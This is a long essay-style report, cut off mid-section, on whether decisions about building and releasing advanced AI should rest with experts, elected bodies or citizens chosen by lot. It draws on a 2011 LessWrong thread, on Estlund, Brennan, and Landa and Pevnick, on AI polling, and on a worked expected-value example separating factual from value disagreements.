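# Choosing who decides on advanced AI: selection by ability, election or lot, and whether rationality can be screened for

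## The question and the terms it needs

Somebody has to decide whether to build an advanced AI system, whether to release it, what safeguards it needs, and when to stop. Some proposals would give these decisions to the most able people, some to elected representatives, and some to ordinary citizens chosen by lottery. Combinations of these methods are common. Defenders of rule by the able often add that elections cannot find the right people because they reward persuasion rather than judgement. Judgement here means the ability to form accurate beliefs and make sound decisions under uncertainty.

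### The exchange of 2011

A blunt early version of this argument appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. In *Self-improving AGI* (2011), a user asked how openly people should discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work), particularly AGI that could improve itself. The post was poorly received, and in an edit dated 8 July the user summarized the argument in numbered points. The first point was that either democracy has value in itself and the decision to build and release AGI should follow public opinion, or the decision should rest on "rational expert opinion" and partly or wholly exclude the public.

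The author chose the second option. A democratic decision would require the consent of a majority of people worldwide, and the author saw no way to make billions of people good judges of the question without augmenting their brains. The post therefore favoured a semi-covert international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

One commenter offered a middle way. Each community would send a few of its cleverest members, with a mandate either to argue for its interests or to choose a further tier of representatives. Nobody would feel wholly shut out, and only a tiny fraction of the population would need to learn the subject. Five claims came out of the thread:

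1. The public cannot judge the matter. The post's author held this throughout, and expected most people to reject AGI even after a thorough explanation.
2. Elected representatives would be the people best at persuasion. This was the author's reply to the commenter: a vote would favour those who exploit voters' psychological weaknesses, and the result would be the politicians we already have.
3. The most rational people would all agree. This was the author's too. Given sound estimates of probability and shared premises, such people should in theory be unanimous, whether for or against.
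4. Only another elite could choose such people. The author again, who supposed that the public would not be flattered.
5. A small group is easier to educate or to bribe. This one came from the commenter, who was talking about politicians and did not claim that the system would be better overall. The author agreed.

The five claims are separable, and this report tests each one. Voters could be poor judges of AGI and still be decent judges of whom to trust about it, in which case the first claim is true and the second false. The fourth does not follow from the second either, because a lottery among people who pass an open examination is neither a popular vote nor a hand-picked circle, although whoever writes the examination may well belong to an elite. The fifth supports arguments both for and against a small group, which would be easier to teach but also easier to bribe.

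The third claim matters more than its brief appearance suggests. If it is true, one sufficiently rational person would be enough, so the size and make-up of the body hardly matter and it needs no rule for settling disputes. If it is false, the outcome depends on that rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had made a similar point about democracy in *Applause Lights* (2007). At a conference that year, a speaker called for democratic, multinational development of AI. Yudkowsky asked him to compare two cases. In one, a consortium of democracies builds the AI amid the usual lobbying, with some groups favoured and others cheated. In the other, rebels in a basement build it and have it poll everyone on Earth and obey the majority. Yudkowsky asked which was more democratic and whether either was safe. He wanted to learn whether the speaker thought voting was morally right or merely good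 enough in practice. The speaker cited the Human Genome Project, but when Yudkowsky asked how interest groups would resolve their conflicts in a structure of that kind, the speaker did not know. Yudkowsky concluded that "democratic" means little without a specific mechanism for resolving conflicts. "Let the most rational decide" likewise means little until its defenders can explain how to identify those people and what happens when they disagree.

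Several commenters touched on a flaw in the case for the first claim. The author predicted that the public would refuse AGI and counted that refusal as a mistake, but it might be right. One commenter asked whether it would be better for people to know about the project and forbid it, or scrutinise it intensely, than for some group to botch it in obscurity. Another argued that a secret project would catch fewer of its own errors because fewer people would read the code. The author's main evidence of public incompetence was that about 40% of Americans believe in creationism. A reply drew a different lesson from the same numbers, that people will accept a great deal if someone keeps explaining how they would benefit, and added that the vote need not happen only once. The public might still judge badly, but an expected "no" is poor evidence of that.

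In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, launched a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. According to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the ban would stay until there is both "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". The 2011 author treated expert and public agreement as alternatives, but the statement requires both, so either group could keep the ban in place by withholding its agreement. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, so it is no longer accurate to describe experts as keen and the public as frightened. In the institute's own US poll, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists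 agree that it is safe and controllable. A campaigner's poll deserves some caution, but the result is awkward for the first claim because these respondents want experts to have a say.

### Terms

When the commenter proposed representatives, the author asked how a body could be representative if only the cleverest sat on it. They were partly arguing about the word "representative", which has at least two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Representation* sets them out, following the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. In the first sense, the people being represented have authorised their representatives to act for them and can hold them to account. In the second, representatives resemble the people they represent in looks, interests or experiences. The commenter's delegates would be representative in the first sense but could not be in the second, because a group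 of the cleverest does not mirror the community that sent it. A random sample of citizens roughly mirrors the community, but no citizen chose its members. Some theorists, however, count a lottery as a form of authorisation. Calling a panel on AI "representative" therefore means little unless its sponsors say which sense they mean.

Epistocracy is a system that distributes political power by knowledge or competence rather than equally. The philosopher David Estlund uses the word for rule by the knowers. A panel of experts with the power to forbid the release of an AI system is a small epistocracy, but a panel that only advises an elected government is not, at least on paper, because the government still makes the decision.

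Authority is a right to decide for others that gives them a duty to comply. It is different from being likely to decide well. A doctor knows better than the patient which treatment will work, but the doctor's right to carry it out comes mainly from the patient's consent, as Estlund (2009) points out in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*.

A screen is a test or review that candidates must pass before anyone can choose them. An election, appointment or lottery must then select members from those who pass. Selection by ability can therefore often be combined with election. For example, a country could in principle elect its leaders from among people who had passed an examination.

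Sortition means choosing members by lottery, from the whole population or from a pool. Its best-known use is the citizens' assembly, a body of ordinary people, usually balanced by age, sex and region, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Co-optation means that existing members choose new ones. It comes closest to what the 2011 author meant by the fourth claim, but it doesn't specify who picks the first members.

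Capture is control of a body by an interest that the body was meant to judge. It can work through money, dependence, pressure or shared outlook, and the bribery in the fifth claim is its crudest form.

The encyclopedia entry describes the political theorist Jane Mansbridge's two models of how people can get others to act for them. Under a sanctions model, people watch their agents closely and punish bad behaviour. Under a selection model, they choose agents who already want what they want. Mansbridge thinks that real arrangements always mix the two, and that the selection model works only where the agent has independent reasons to pursue the same goals. A plan to find the most rational people and trust them is a selection model without a check for shared goals, since a reasoning test may show how well someone would pursue a goal but not whose goal it would be.

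### Why AI sharpens the question

Arguments about rule by the wise are ancient, and most of them concern ordinary government, where a bad tax can be repealed. Some decisions about AI may be impossible to reverse. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in November 2026 that humanity is nearing a point beyond which people could lose control of far more powerful machines. That is a forecast, and nobody has shown that such a point exists or where it lies. But the possibility is enough to change how a decision should be weighed.

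A commenter in the 2011 thread wrote the problem down as an inequality. Let U stand for how good a state of the world is, and call an AI "friendly" if its goals are safe for people:

U(no AI) − U(unfriendly AI) ≫ U(friendly AI) − U(no AI)

The loss L if a release goes wrong is far larger than the gain G if it goes well. Let p be the probability that it goes well. If the only alternative is to have no AI at all, release is worth it when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, or equivalently when p is greater than L/(L + G). If the loss is nine times the gain, the decider needs to be more than 90% sure. If it is ninety-nine times the gain, the threshold is 99%. Near such a threshold, a small error in p is enough to produce the wrong decision, which is about the best argument for caring how good the deciders' judgement is. The formula is also a problem for the third claim, because two people who agree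 on p can still vote in opposite ways if they weigh the loss differently.

Many people affected by decisions on advanced AI would have no say in them. The 2011 author noted that AGI would affect everyone, while the world "doesn't consist entirely of the US". *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favour immediate federal regulation and 63% favour a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to allow time for safeguards. Even a US government that followed those wishes exactly would be acting for only about 4% of the world's population. An election authorises a body to act only for those who could vote in it, so defenders of elections also need to explain what would authorise that body to decide for everyone else.

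At present, a few companies make many of the decisions about advanced AI. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, told CBS in November 2025 that he was deeply uncomfortable with this. When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, he answered, "No one" (Fortune, 2025). In a reply a year later, Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026) defends the lack of a vote by arguing that fear outweighs everything else in voters' minds, that a society that voted on every advance would probably stop advancing, and that customers already steer the industry through the market. The last argument is weaker than it looks, because the market doesn't reflect the wishes of people who bear AI's risks without buying it.

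In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that his essays constantly call for legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. Lovely objects that no one voted to build a machine to replace people in the first place. Amodei is talking about how to govern the technology, while Lovely is talking about whether to create it. A body could have a good claim to decide one of these questions and no claim to decide the other.

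### The order of work

Setting up a body of this kind, or judging an existing one, involves six tasks, each of which depends on answers from the ones before it. The 2011 thread went almost straight to the fourth, which is a natural but bad place to start.

1. Define the decision. Building an AGI, releasing it and regulating it are different decisions, and the 2011 post ran the first two together. The founders also have to state whether the body will bind anyone or only advise, and how much of its work concerns facts and how much concerns values.
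2. Settle the entitlement. What reason would the people who lose the argument have to comply? A body without a good answer can still give advice.
3. Measure. This means deciding what good judgement amounts to for the decision in hand, and then looking for a test that predicts it. If no such test exists, there is no point in a screen.
4. Select. The founders choose the number of members and the route by which they arrive: election, lottery, appointment or co-optation, with or without a screen in front. This has to wait for the third task, because the case for a screen depends on how well the test predicts and on how far the screened pool drifts from the population.
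5. Protect. Members of a small body with power over a rich industry become targets on the day they take their seats. Rules on money, later employment and length of term belong here.
6. Check. The body writes down its reasons and its probabilities, someone compares them with what happened, and someone outside can demand explanations and remove members. For decisions that nobody can reverse, a check after the event comes too late. The checking has to begin on smaller decisions, early enough to replace the members before the large one arrives.

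## Does better judgement give a right to decide?

Even if the founders of an AI body had a perfect test of judgement and appointed only people who passed it, someone who disliked one of the body's rulings could still ask why she has to obey it. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the members' better judgement is a good enough reason.

### The case for the competent

John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century liberal philosopher, thought that better judgement entitled some people to extra votes. Under his scheme of plural voting, every voter would have at least one vote and the better educated would have more. Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, finds two motives behind the scheme. Mill wanted to prevent the largest and least educated class from being able to control politics without giving anyone reasons. He also thought that institutions should openly recognise that some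 opinions are worth more than others. Mill wanted a literacy test for voters too, so his scheme would have screened people as well as giving some of them more votes.

Estlund rejects plural voting but calls it formidable, because it can accommodate Aristotle's objection to rule by the wise. Plato would have given all power to the few who know best, and Aristotle answered that a larger group can outperform a smaller and wiser one. Estlund illustrates this with a standardised test, on which the best scorer alone would do worse than the top several scorers working together. Mill can accept Aristotle's point, since under plural voting everybody votes and the educated merely count for more. Mulligan's *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century* defends a modern version, which extends the vote as widely as possible and weights each vote by the voter's competence. Mill himself acknowledged the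 scheme's weak point when he wrote that, of two people who disagree, the wiser has a claim to more weight, but "the difficulty is in ascertaining which of the two it is".

Jason Brennan, a political philosopher, starts from a right that people already have in court. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, imagines three juries. The first ignores the trial and convicts anyway. The second pays some attention but convicts out of wishful thinking and a belief in bizarre conspiracy theories. The third convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. In each case, Brennan argues, the defendant has no duty to accept the verdict, and a state that knowingly enforced it would act unjustly. He then extends the point from jurors to voters:

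1. It is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, through a decision that incompetent or morally unreasonable people make, or that anyone makes in an incompetent or unreasonable way. Brennan calls this the competence principle.
2. Governments impose their decisions by force, and those decisions often have effects of this size.
3. Voters choose who will wield that force, and a bad choice can be disastrous.
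4. Many voters are ignorant, irrational or morally unreasonable about politics.
5. Universal suffrage is therefore unjust.

This doesn't yet show that a restricted vote would be any better, which Brennan argues separately.

The principle concerns how people decide, whether or not they happen to be right. Brennan gives the example of a doctor who asks a witchdoctor what to prescribe and follows the letters that float up in alphabet soup. Even if the drug turns out to be the correct one, the doctor has exposed the patient to a risk that nobody should have to bear. Similarly, a jury's good decisions in all its other cases don't justify enforcing the one it bungled.

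Applied to AI, this standard is demanding for experts too. A panel of experts that approved a release after skimming the safety report would have no authority over that release, even if it had been careful with a decision the month before. Outsiders could only tell whether the panel had been careful if it wrote down how it reached its decision. Strictly, the principle covers decisions imposed by force, and a company that releases a model doesn't usually threaten anyone. But Brennan's underlying reason, that it is unjust to expose people to undue risk, applies reasonably well to the company, since the people a bad release would harm can't opt out of it, just as a defendant can't opt out of a trial.

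One reply to Brennan is that a crowd of poor judges may still judge well collectively. He answers that most democratic theorists no longer think the mathematical models behind this hope, such as the jury theorem, apply to real elections. Other critics object to the analogy between juries and electorates. They argue that a right depends partly on how hard it is to enforce, and that a court can secure a competent jury far more easily than a state can secure a competent electorate. This is a fair objection to testing millions of voters, but a weak one to testing twenty candidates for a committee.

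*Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* argues that excluding incompetent voters cannot guarantee that those who remain will decide competently, a problem that does apply to a committee. The paper shifts the main duty to political parties. If every party on the ballot is sound, voters can easily meet their own obligation. The equivalent for AI would be to screen the options before screening the people who choose among them. A body that can choose only among release plans that have already passed a safety review has less need for exceptional members.

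### From expert to boss

Brennan, following Estlund's analysis, divides the usual argument for rule by the competent into three claims: some political questions have correct answers; some citizens know more of those answers than others; and greater knowledge justifies giving those citizens authority over the rest. Estlund accepts the first two, and even agrees that giving the right issues to the right experts would produce better decisions. He rejects the third, asking "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", and calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

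Estlund uses religion to test whether knowing best gives anyone a right to rule. Suppose that one religion is true, and that its followers therefore know best what a government should do. If knowledge brought authority, they would have a right to rule everyone else, including people who sincerely doubt that they have this knowledge. Most people reject that conclusion, and Estlund thinks this doubt is why the followers have no such right. He therefore proposes that nobody has legitimate power over others without a justification that all qualified points of view could accept. A racist's belief that his own race should rule does not qualify, so it gives him no veto. But a mistaken view can still qualify, so the state may not coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine even if the pope does know God's will.

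Critics have asked whether there is any principled way to separate qualified from disqualified views, and Estlund leaves the list of disqualifications open. This gap would soon matter with AI, because some people think that any AGI would probably kill everyone, while others would welcome machines that replaced humanity. The founders of an AI body would have to decide whose objections count before they could claim that nobody had a good objection.

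The requirement is hard for any examination to meet, because reasonable people can agree that competence exists and still disagree about where to draw the line. Brennan, who accepts the requirement, describes complaints against a voter exam. Sally, for example, knows nothing about the candidates, but she knows that her clever and reasonable sister does, and she votes as her sister advises. She would fail the exam, though she may be a competent voter. An exam might also test economics when one candidate threatens civil liberties so badly that a reasonable person would think economics irrelevant to that election. An exam for an AI panel would face the same dispute over how much machine learning, law, ethics or history to include.

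Estlund's other objection, the demographic objection, would apply even if everyone agreed on the exam. The people who pass may share a hidden bias that cancels the advantage of their knowledge. Estlund first raised this objection against Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Higher education goes disproportionately to certain races and classes, so the extra votes would compound any biases that come with that background, even if everyone acted in good faith. He and Brennan agree that it is not unjust in itself if some groups pass more often than others. The objection concerns the quality of the decisions, and it holds as long as there is a reasonable worry about bias that nobody can show to be groundless.

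An AI panel seems especially exposed to bias. The people most likely to pass a hard test on AI are those who chose to devote their careers to it, and many of them expect it to do great good or own shares in AI companies. Landa and Pevnick, in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, suggest a less obvious bias, a higher tolerance of risk among people with outstanding educations. If the members all gave too little weight to the loss from a bad release, they would approve releases too early even if they estimated every probability correctly, so a forecasting test would not reveal the problem.

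### Brennan's answers

Brennan denies arguing that expertise gives anyone a right to rule. He replaces the third claim with what he calls an anti-authority tenet: when people are ignorant, incompetent or morally unreasonable about politics, this justifies *not* giving them authority over others. He can therefore argue that the incompetent should not rule without having to show that experts should.

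This is a good answer for an electorate, where a modest exam might leave millions of people with the vote. It is much less helpful for choosing a small body of the most rational people. A committee of twelve excludes nearly everyone who is competent as well as the incompetent, and the anti-authority tenet gives no reason to exclude the competent. The founders would have to return to the claim that Brennan gave up, that the best should command the merely good, or justify the choice of those twelve in some other way, such as election, appointment by an elected government, or a lottery among all who passed.

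Brennan later replied to the demographic objection, in a 2018 article that Landa and Pevnick cite, that some forms of epistocracy escape it. His example is government by simulated oracle. Everyone takes part in a poll that also records their political knowledge and background, and statisticians estimate what the same population would want if it were well informed. No group gets extra power for passing a test, so it doesn't matter who passes. But somebody still has to decide which knowledge to test and which statistical model to use, and reasonable people could disagree about both.

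In his last answer, Brennan concedes that restricted suffrage fails the acceptability requirement and is to that extent unjust, but he argues that universal suffrage is worse. He suggests that restricted suffrage is about as unjust as a minimum voting age, which also divides citizens at a line that reasonable people could dispute. Universal suffrage, in his view, is about as unjust as enforcing every jury verdict, even when everyone knows the jury decided incompetently. He adds that restricted suffrage would probably produce better results, though he admits that nobody knows this for sure.

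Estlund and Brennan disagree about less than their conclusions suggest. Both think that some people judge politics better than others, that nobody has a natural right to rule, and that reasonable people could reject the line drawn by a competence test. Estlund thinks this last point rules out giving more power to the more competent, whereas Brennan treats it as one drawback to weigh against others. They also start from different questions, since Estlund asks how a democracy could be fully just under good conditions and Brennan asks which of two flawed systems to prefer. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues against Estlund that a general acceptability requirement does not rule out plural voting.

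Neither side wins this dispute outright, but for AI, those who want experts to decide have more to prove. Brennan's comparison works best when the alternative is letting uninformed voters decide. Here the realistic alternative is an elected government that takes expert advice, since hardly anyone proposes to decide the release of an AI model by referendum. The gain from giving experts the final decision is much less clear when compared with such a government.

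Estlund argues that democracy needs more than fairness to justify it. If fairness were enough, he points out, a government could replace every vote with a coin flip, because every citizen would be equally unable to affect the result. People want their views to count because they expect those views to lead to better decisions than a coin flip would. Likewise, defenders of citizens' assemblies have to show that the people drawn by lot will decide reasonably well, not only that the draw is fair.

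### Equality and reliability

Most of the objections so far depend on doubt about who the experts are. The philosopher Niko Kolodny offers one that would apply even without that doubt. In *Rule Over None II* (2014), he grounds democracy in social equality. He argues that people have a claim not to stand beneath others in a hierarchy, and that unequal power over common decisions puts them there, however wisely the powerful use it. Estlund makes a similar point about unequal voting. A minority outvoted on one question can win on the next, but a law that gives some people more votes than others makes the subordination formal and permanent.

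Daniel Viehoff has also defended equality as a ground of democratic authority, but in *Authority and Expertise* he reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. He grants that political expertise exists, and he doesn't rely on any special requirement of acceptability. He thinks the only plausible argument for obeying experts is that their authority makes up for other people's unreliability. So experts have authority only if people who adopt a policy of obeying them don't then face much the same problem that the authority was meant to solve.

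Someone who cannot tell whether an AI model is safe may decide to obey the safety experts, but she then has to work out who they are and whether a given order falls within their expertise. She may be no better at that than at judging the model, and then obedience gains her little. The 2011 LessWrong author held that the public could not judge AGI and that only another elite could pick the people who can. If Viehoff is right, these two claims are in tension, because the less able the public is to recognise good judges, the weaker those judges' claim to its obedience.

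The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on reasons they already have. Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that, on this account, people don't need to understand the authority's reasoning as long as they can assess its track record. A panel that had published hundreds of predictions and their outcomes would have a better claim to obedience than one that offered only its members' degrees.

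Rost examines giving a superintelligent AI binding authority over some limited field, a case in which nobody could doubt the expert's ability. The political scientist Robert Dahl had argued against rule by guardians partly because no identifiable group of people has ever shown the necessary competence. A superintelligence might appear to have it, but Rost finds that the arrangement still fails four of six tests drawn from political theory and AI safety. Better design might fix two of the failures, which concern the limits of the AI's remit and how well the institution would hold up under stress. The other two look harder to fix, because citizens could not follow the AI's reasons or effectively contest its power. That lack of control would leave them dominated even if the AI never mistreated them. The standard is severe, since Rost counts failure on any one test as disqualifying and admits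 that existing institutions do not pass all six perfectly. But the case shows that some objections to rule by experts do not depend on how competent the experts are.

The argument from equality still leaves room for expert bodies. Democracies give considerable power to central banks, courts and regulators. According to Rost, such delegation works because legislatures or voters can monitor the body, judge its performance and take the power back. An AI panel that an elected government could overrule or dissolve would leave citizens with an equal, if distant, say. The semi-covert project in the 2011 post would not, because citizens could not take back power they did not know about.

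### Elected representatives as an epistocracy

Landa and Pevnick think both sides have misdescribed the choice. Estlund's defence of democracy as a system in which nobody stands permanently above anybody else fits a direct democracy, where citizens vote on the laws. In a representative democracy, a few hundred people make the laws and have wide freedom between elections. Landa and Pevnick quote the philosopher Jean Hampton: "They rule and we don't". If the system works well, these representatives make better decisions than the public would have made directly. Landa and Pevnick therefore regard representative democracy as already a form of epistocracy, and a defensible one.

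Landa and Pevnick describe two ways in which elections could produce competent rulers. In the first, which they call the treatment model, holding office leads people to make better decisions. A legislator's vote is far more likely to change the result than an ordinary citizen's vote in a referendum, so the legislator has more reason to study the question. She also has to face the voters again, which gives her a reason to use what she learns for their benefit. Both effects are necessary, because power over the result without accountability might only increase the temptation to serve oneself. Landa and Pevnick suspect that this could be worse than having neither.

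In the second, the selection model, voters replace poor performers and keep good ones. They will sometimes choose badly, but the claim is only that, over repeated elections under good rules, the mistakes will be rarer and smaller than the improvements. Voters don't need to be experts to do this, because judging results is easier than judging plans. For example, seeing that the economy is doing badly takes much less knowledge than knowing how to fix it.

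Landa and Pevnick argue that Estlund's objections do not defeat either model. The treatment model would work even if all citizens were equally able to begin with, so nobody has to agree on who the superior people are. The selection model has no closed list of eligible rulers, and if those in office share a harmful bias, voters who see the bad results can choose different people. They add that taking turns would not be enough by itself. If a country gave everyone an intelligence test every four years and let only the top tenth vote, power would change hands, but the objections would still apply.

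In a later draft chapter, Landa and Pevnick (2022) answer the worry that people who disagree about the right policy cannot agree on which system finds it more often. We can tell before an election that a prediction market will forecast the result better than an astrologer, because the market gives people with good information a reason to reveal it. Defenders of screening could likewise argue for a test by explaining why it should work, rather than by getting everyone to accept its answers. Landa and Pevnick also distinguish technical expertise, which may be the only kind a brilliant AI researcher has, from two kinds that a policymaker needs: the ability to weigh what technical experts propose, and a sense of what is politically feasible.

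Landa and Pevnick's argument removes the simple opposition between the competent and the elected. The remaining question is how able people come to hold power and who can remove them. The argument is also conditional, since Landa and Pevnick present both models as aspirations and concede that many existing democracies fall well short of them.

Electoral accountability is also harder to apply to AI, because it works best when voters see the results of a decision before the next election. The harm from an AI decision could take ten years to appear, or it could be irreversible. Voters can punish a government for a dangerous release only if they can still hold elections. Minor incidents would give them earlier evidence, but accountability is weakest for the decisions that make people want an expert body.

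An appointed panel would not obviously do better. Its members would have great power over the result and, if nobody could remove them, no accountability. Landa and Pevnick fear that combination, and make the same complaint about a legislature chosen purely by lot. They also doubt that single-subject bodies can govern well. A health assembly might find the best health policy without knowing what else the money could have bought, and separate assemblies might all happen to burden the same people. A panel that decided only on AI could forbid a data centre without weighing the jobs or defence plans that depended on it. This is a reason to give such a panel a safety veto or an advisory role, and to leave the wider trade-offs to a government.

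### Whose norms should an AI follow?

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) apply the dispute to the narrower question of which norms an AI system should follow. They call an approach epistocratic if it takes the norms from ethical theories or from experts in ethics, and democratic if the people affected choose them. They separate the choice of norms from the question of how to train a system to follow them. Constitutional AI, for example, trains a model on a written list of principles, but either a philosopher or a public vote could supply the list.

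Steingrüber and Baum argue that if anyone could prove which norms were correct, the proof would justify imposing them. Nobody can, because reasonable people disagree about what is right and even about whether there is a single right answer. Supporters of democracy hope to justify norms politically instead, on the grounds that a result is legitimate if everyone affected has a say, even though nobody can prove it correct.

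Steingrüber and Baum take the strongest version of this case to rest on coercion. Suppose your AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its norms forbid it. It has not commanded you to do anything, but whoever set its norms has used it to restrict what you can do. To turn this into an argument for democratic norms, they say, democrats have to establish four claims, and each one meets resistance:

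1. *An AI's norms can coerce people.* They can only if people have no easy alternative. If you can use a different assistant, or walk to the shop, the refusal coerces you no more than a vegan supermarket does.
2. *The coercion would be unjustified.* Democrats say that nobody knows which norms are right, yet they seem confident that coercion is wrong. There may also be rational ways to choose norms under uncertainty without asking the public.
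3. *A democratic procedure would justify it.* The procedure has norms of its own, such as equal votes, which some people may reasonably reject. And people who disagree deeply may agree on so little that the result cannot guide an AI.
4. *Experts could not solve the problem.* They might, by making sure that several AIs with different norms are always available, or by defending their choice with a rule for moral uncertainty.

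The rule that Steingrüber and Baum mention is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. For each moral theory *i*, let *cᵢ* be the probability that it is correct and *wᵢ*(*a*) how good the theory rates an action *a*. The rule selects the action with the highest total:

E(*a*) = *c*₁*w*₁(*a*) + *c*₂*w*₂(*a*) + …

Suppose the designers give a 20% chance to a theory that rates buying meat as seriously wrong (−10) and an 80% chance to one that rates it as mildly good (+1). The total is (0.2 × −10) + (0.8 × 1) = −1.2. If refusing scores zero, the rule requires the assistant to refuse, although its designers think buying the meat is probably fine. Whoever chooses the probabilities and the ratings in effect chooses the norm. The rule gives experts a disciplined way to handle their own doubts, but a user can still raise Estlund's question by asking why the designers' numbers should govern her shopping.

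Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither expert judgement nor democratic choice may be enough alone. Experts cannot prove their norms correct, and supporters of democratic choice cannot yet show that a vote would legitimise anything strong enough to be useful. For at least some uses, they favour a mixture, with safeguards against any one AI becoming unavoidable. Experts could set the norms for some situations and the public for others. The two could also work in stages, for instance with the public saying which considerations matter and experts then adding any it missed or vetoing some it included.

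Their analysis is limited because it relies on people having alternatives. It works for an assistant that will not buy meat, since a dissatisfied user can switch to another, but not for people whom someone else's AI might harm. If a company releases a system that helps strangers build weapons, nobody can escape the danger by choosing a different product. The charge that a few people are imposing their values on everyone is therefore more serious for decisions to build or release a dangerous system than for most decisions about how an assistant should behave.

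### What polls can settle

Public opinion cannot settle the philosophical dispute. Expert rule fails Estlund's requirement if qualified people *could* reasonably object to it, and they could do so even if a large majority liked the idea. Public opinion does affect whether a decision-making body would survive its first unpopular ruling.

In the AI polling described earlier, the Americans who wanted scientists to agree on safety first were giving them the power to hold development back, which is very different from the power to go ahead against the public's wishes. In another poll, those who favoured immediate federal regulation were asking an elected government to act. The two results are consistent with people wanting experts to be able to stop a project and politicians to make the rules, although different people answered the two polls.

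Neither question covered panels of citizens chosen by lot, or whether people would accept a decision that went against them. Support for "scientists" in general may also be weak evidence of support for twelve named scientists who have just approved something frightening. A more useful survey would describe the same AI decision to everyone, vary at random whether experts, elected politicians or citizens chosen by lot had made it, and compare how many of the people who disliked the decision were still willing to comply.

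## Separating questions of fact from questions of value

Suppose a company has paused the training of a powerful AI system after a safety scare, and a panel has to decide whether training may resume. The panel's members may disagree about what is likely to happen or about how much risk is acceptable. Evidence can help resolve the first disagreement but does little to resolve the second, so a panel that confuses the two can spend months collecting data that could never have changed anyone's vote.

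### Splitting one decision

The single question "should the run resume?" contains at least six smaller ones.

| Question | Kind | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is serious harm if the run resumes with the present safeguards? | Fact | Tests of the model, past incidents, forecasts |
| How much would six more months of safety work reduce that risk? | Fact | Results of earlier safety work, forecasts |
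| What would the delay cost in postponed benefits and ground lost to rivals? | Mostly fact | Market data, knowledge of rivals' progress |
| How bad would the harm be, compared with the good that success would do? | Value | Argument, then a decision |
| Do foreigners and future generations count as much as the company's own customers? | Value | Argument, then a decision |
| How much risk may the panel impose on people who never agreed to it? | Value | Argument, then a decision |

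How much harm a delay would do is mostly, but not entirely, a question of fact. The number of months a rival would gain is factual, but how much those months matter depends partly on what the members think of the rival.

A factual question also has to specify an event, a period and any assumptions, and public statements about AI risk often leave these vague. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several such statements. Yoshua Bengio said in 2023 that he saw a 20% probability of AI turning out catastrophic. Dario Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10–25%. In a 2023 survey at leading AI conferences, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, but they were asked to assume that AI could already outperform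 people at every task. These are estimates of different things, and none of them is an estimate of how likely the particular run before the panel is to do harm.

### Two members who agree on the facts

The following example is invented. Omar and Ruth sit on the panel. Both think that resuming the run carries a 1% chance of disaster and a 99% chance of success, and both count success as worth 1 unit and leaving the run stopped as worth 0. Omar counts a disaster as a loss of 50 units, and Ruth counts it as a loss of 500. Each multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results:

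Omar: (0.99 × 1) − (0.01 × 50) = +0.49

Ruth: (0.99 × 1) − (0.01 × 500) = −4.01

Omar votes to resume and Ruth votes against, although they have identical beliefs about what will happen.

The threshold rule from the first section shows when more evidence would settle a disagreement. Omar would resume at any risk below about 2%, and Ruth only below about 0.2%. If new tests put the risk at 0.1%, both would vote to resume, and at 5%, both would refuse. If the tests put it between 0.2% and 2%, they would still disagree, however good the tests were.

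Splitting the question can also reveal a better option. Suppose that six months of safety work would halve the risk to 0.5% but reduce the value of success to 0.9. Waiting and then resuming would score about +0.65 for Omar and −1.60 for Ruth. Both prefer that to resuming now. Ruth would still rather the run never resumed, but they could both vote against an immediate restart.

Omar and Ruth might differ because he counts only people alive today and she includes later generations. Or they might count the same people, but Ruth might think it much worse to cause a disaster than to miss a benefit. In either case, a test of reasoning could not show that one of them is wrong. But if he is imagining a million deaths and she is imagining extinction, part of their dispute is factual, so the panel should agree on what "disaster" means before anyone gives a number.

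Few people have such numbers in mind, and some would object to adding up gains and losses at all. But a vote to resume still implies some limit on how bad the member thinks a disaster would be, and the panel would do better to discuss that judgement openly.

### Would the most rational people agree?

The 2011 LessWrong author thought they would, given sound estimates of probability and shared premises. The best support for this view is a theorem from the game theorist Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). A person's *prior* is the probability she gives to an event before seeing her own evidence, and her *posterior* is the probability she gives it afterwards. Something is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that she knows it, and so on without end. Aumann proved that if two people have the same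 priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence.

Aumann illustrates the idea with a coin. Two people consider every possible bias of the coin equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw. Both now know the coin has landed once each way, so both move to 1/2.

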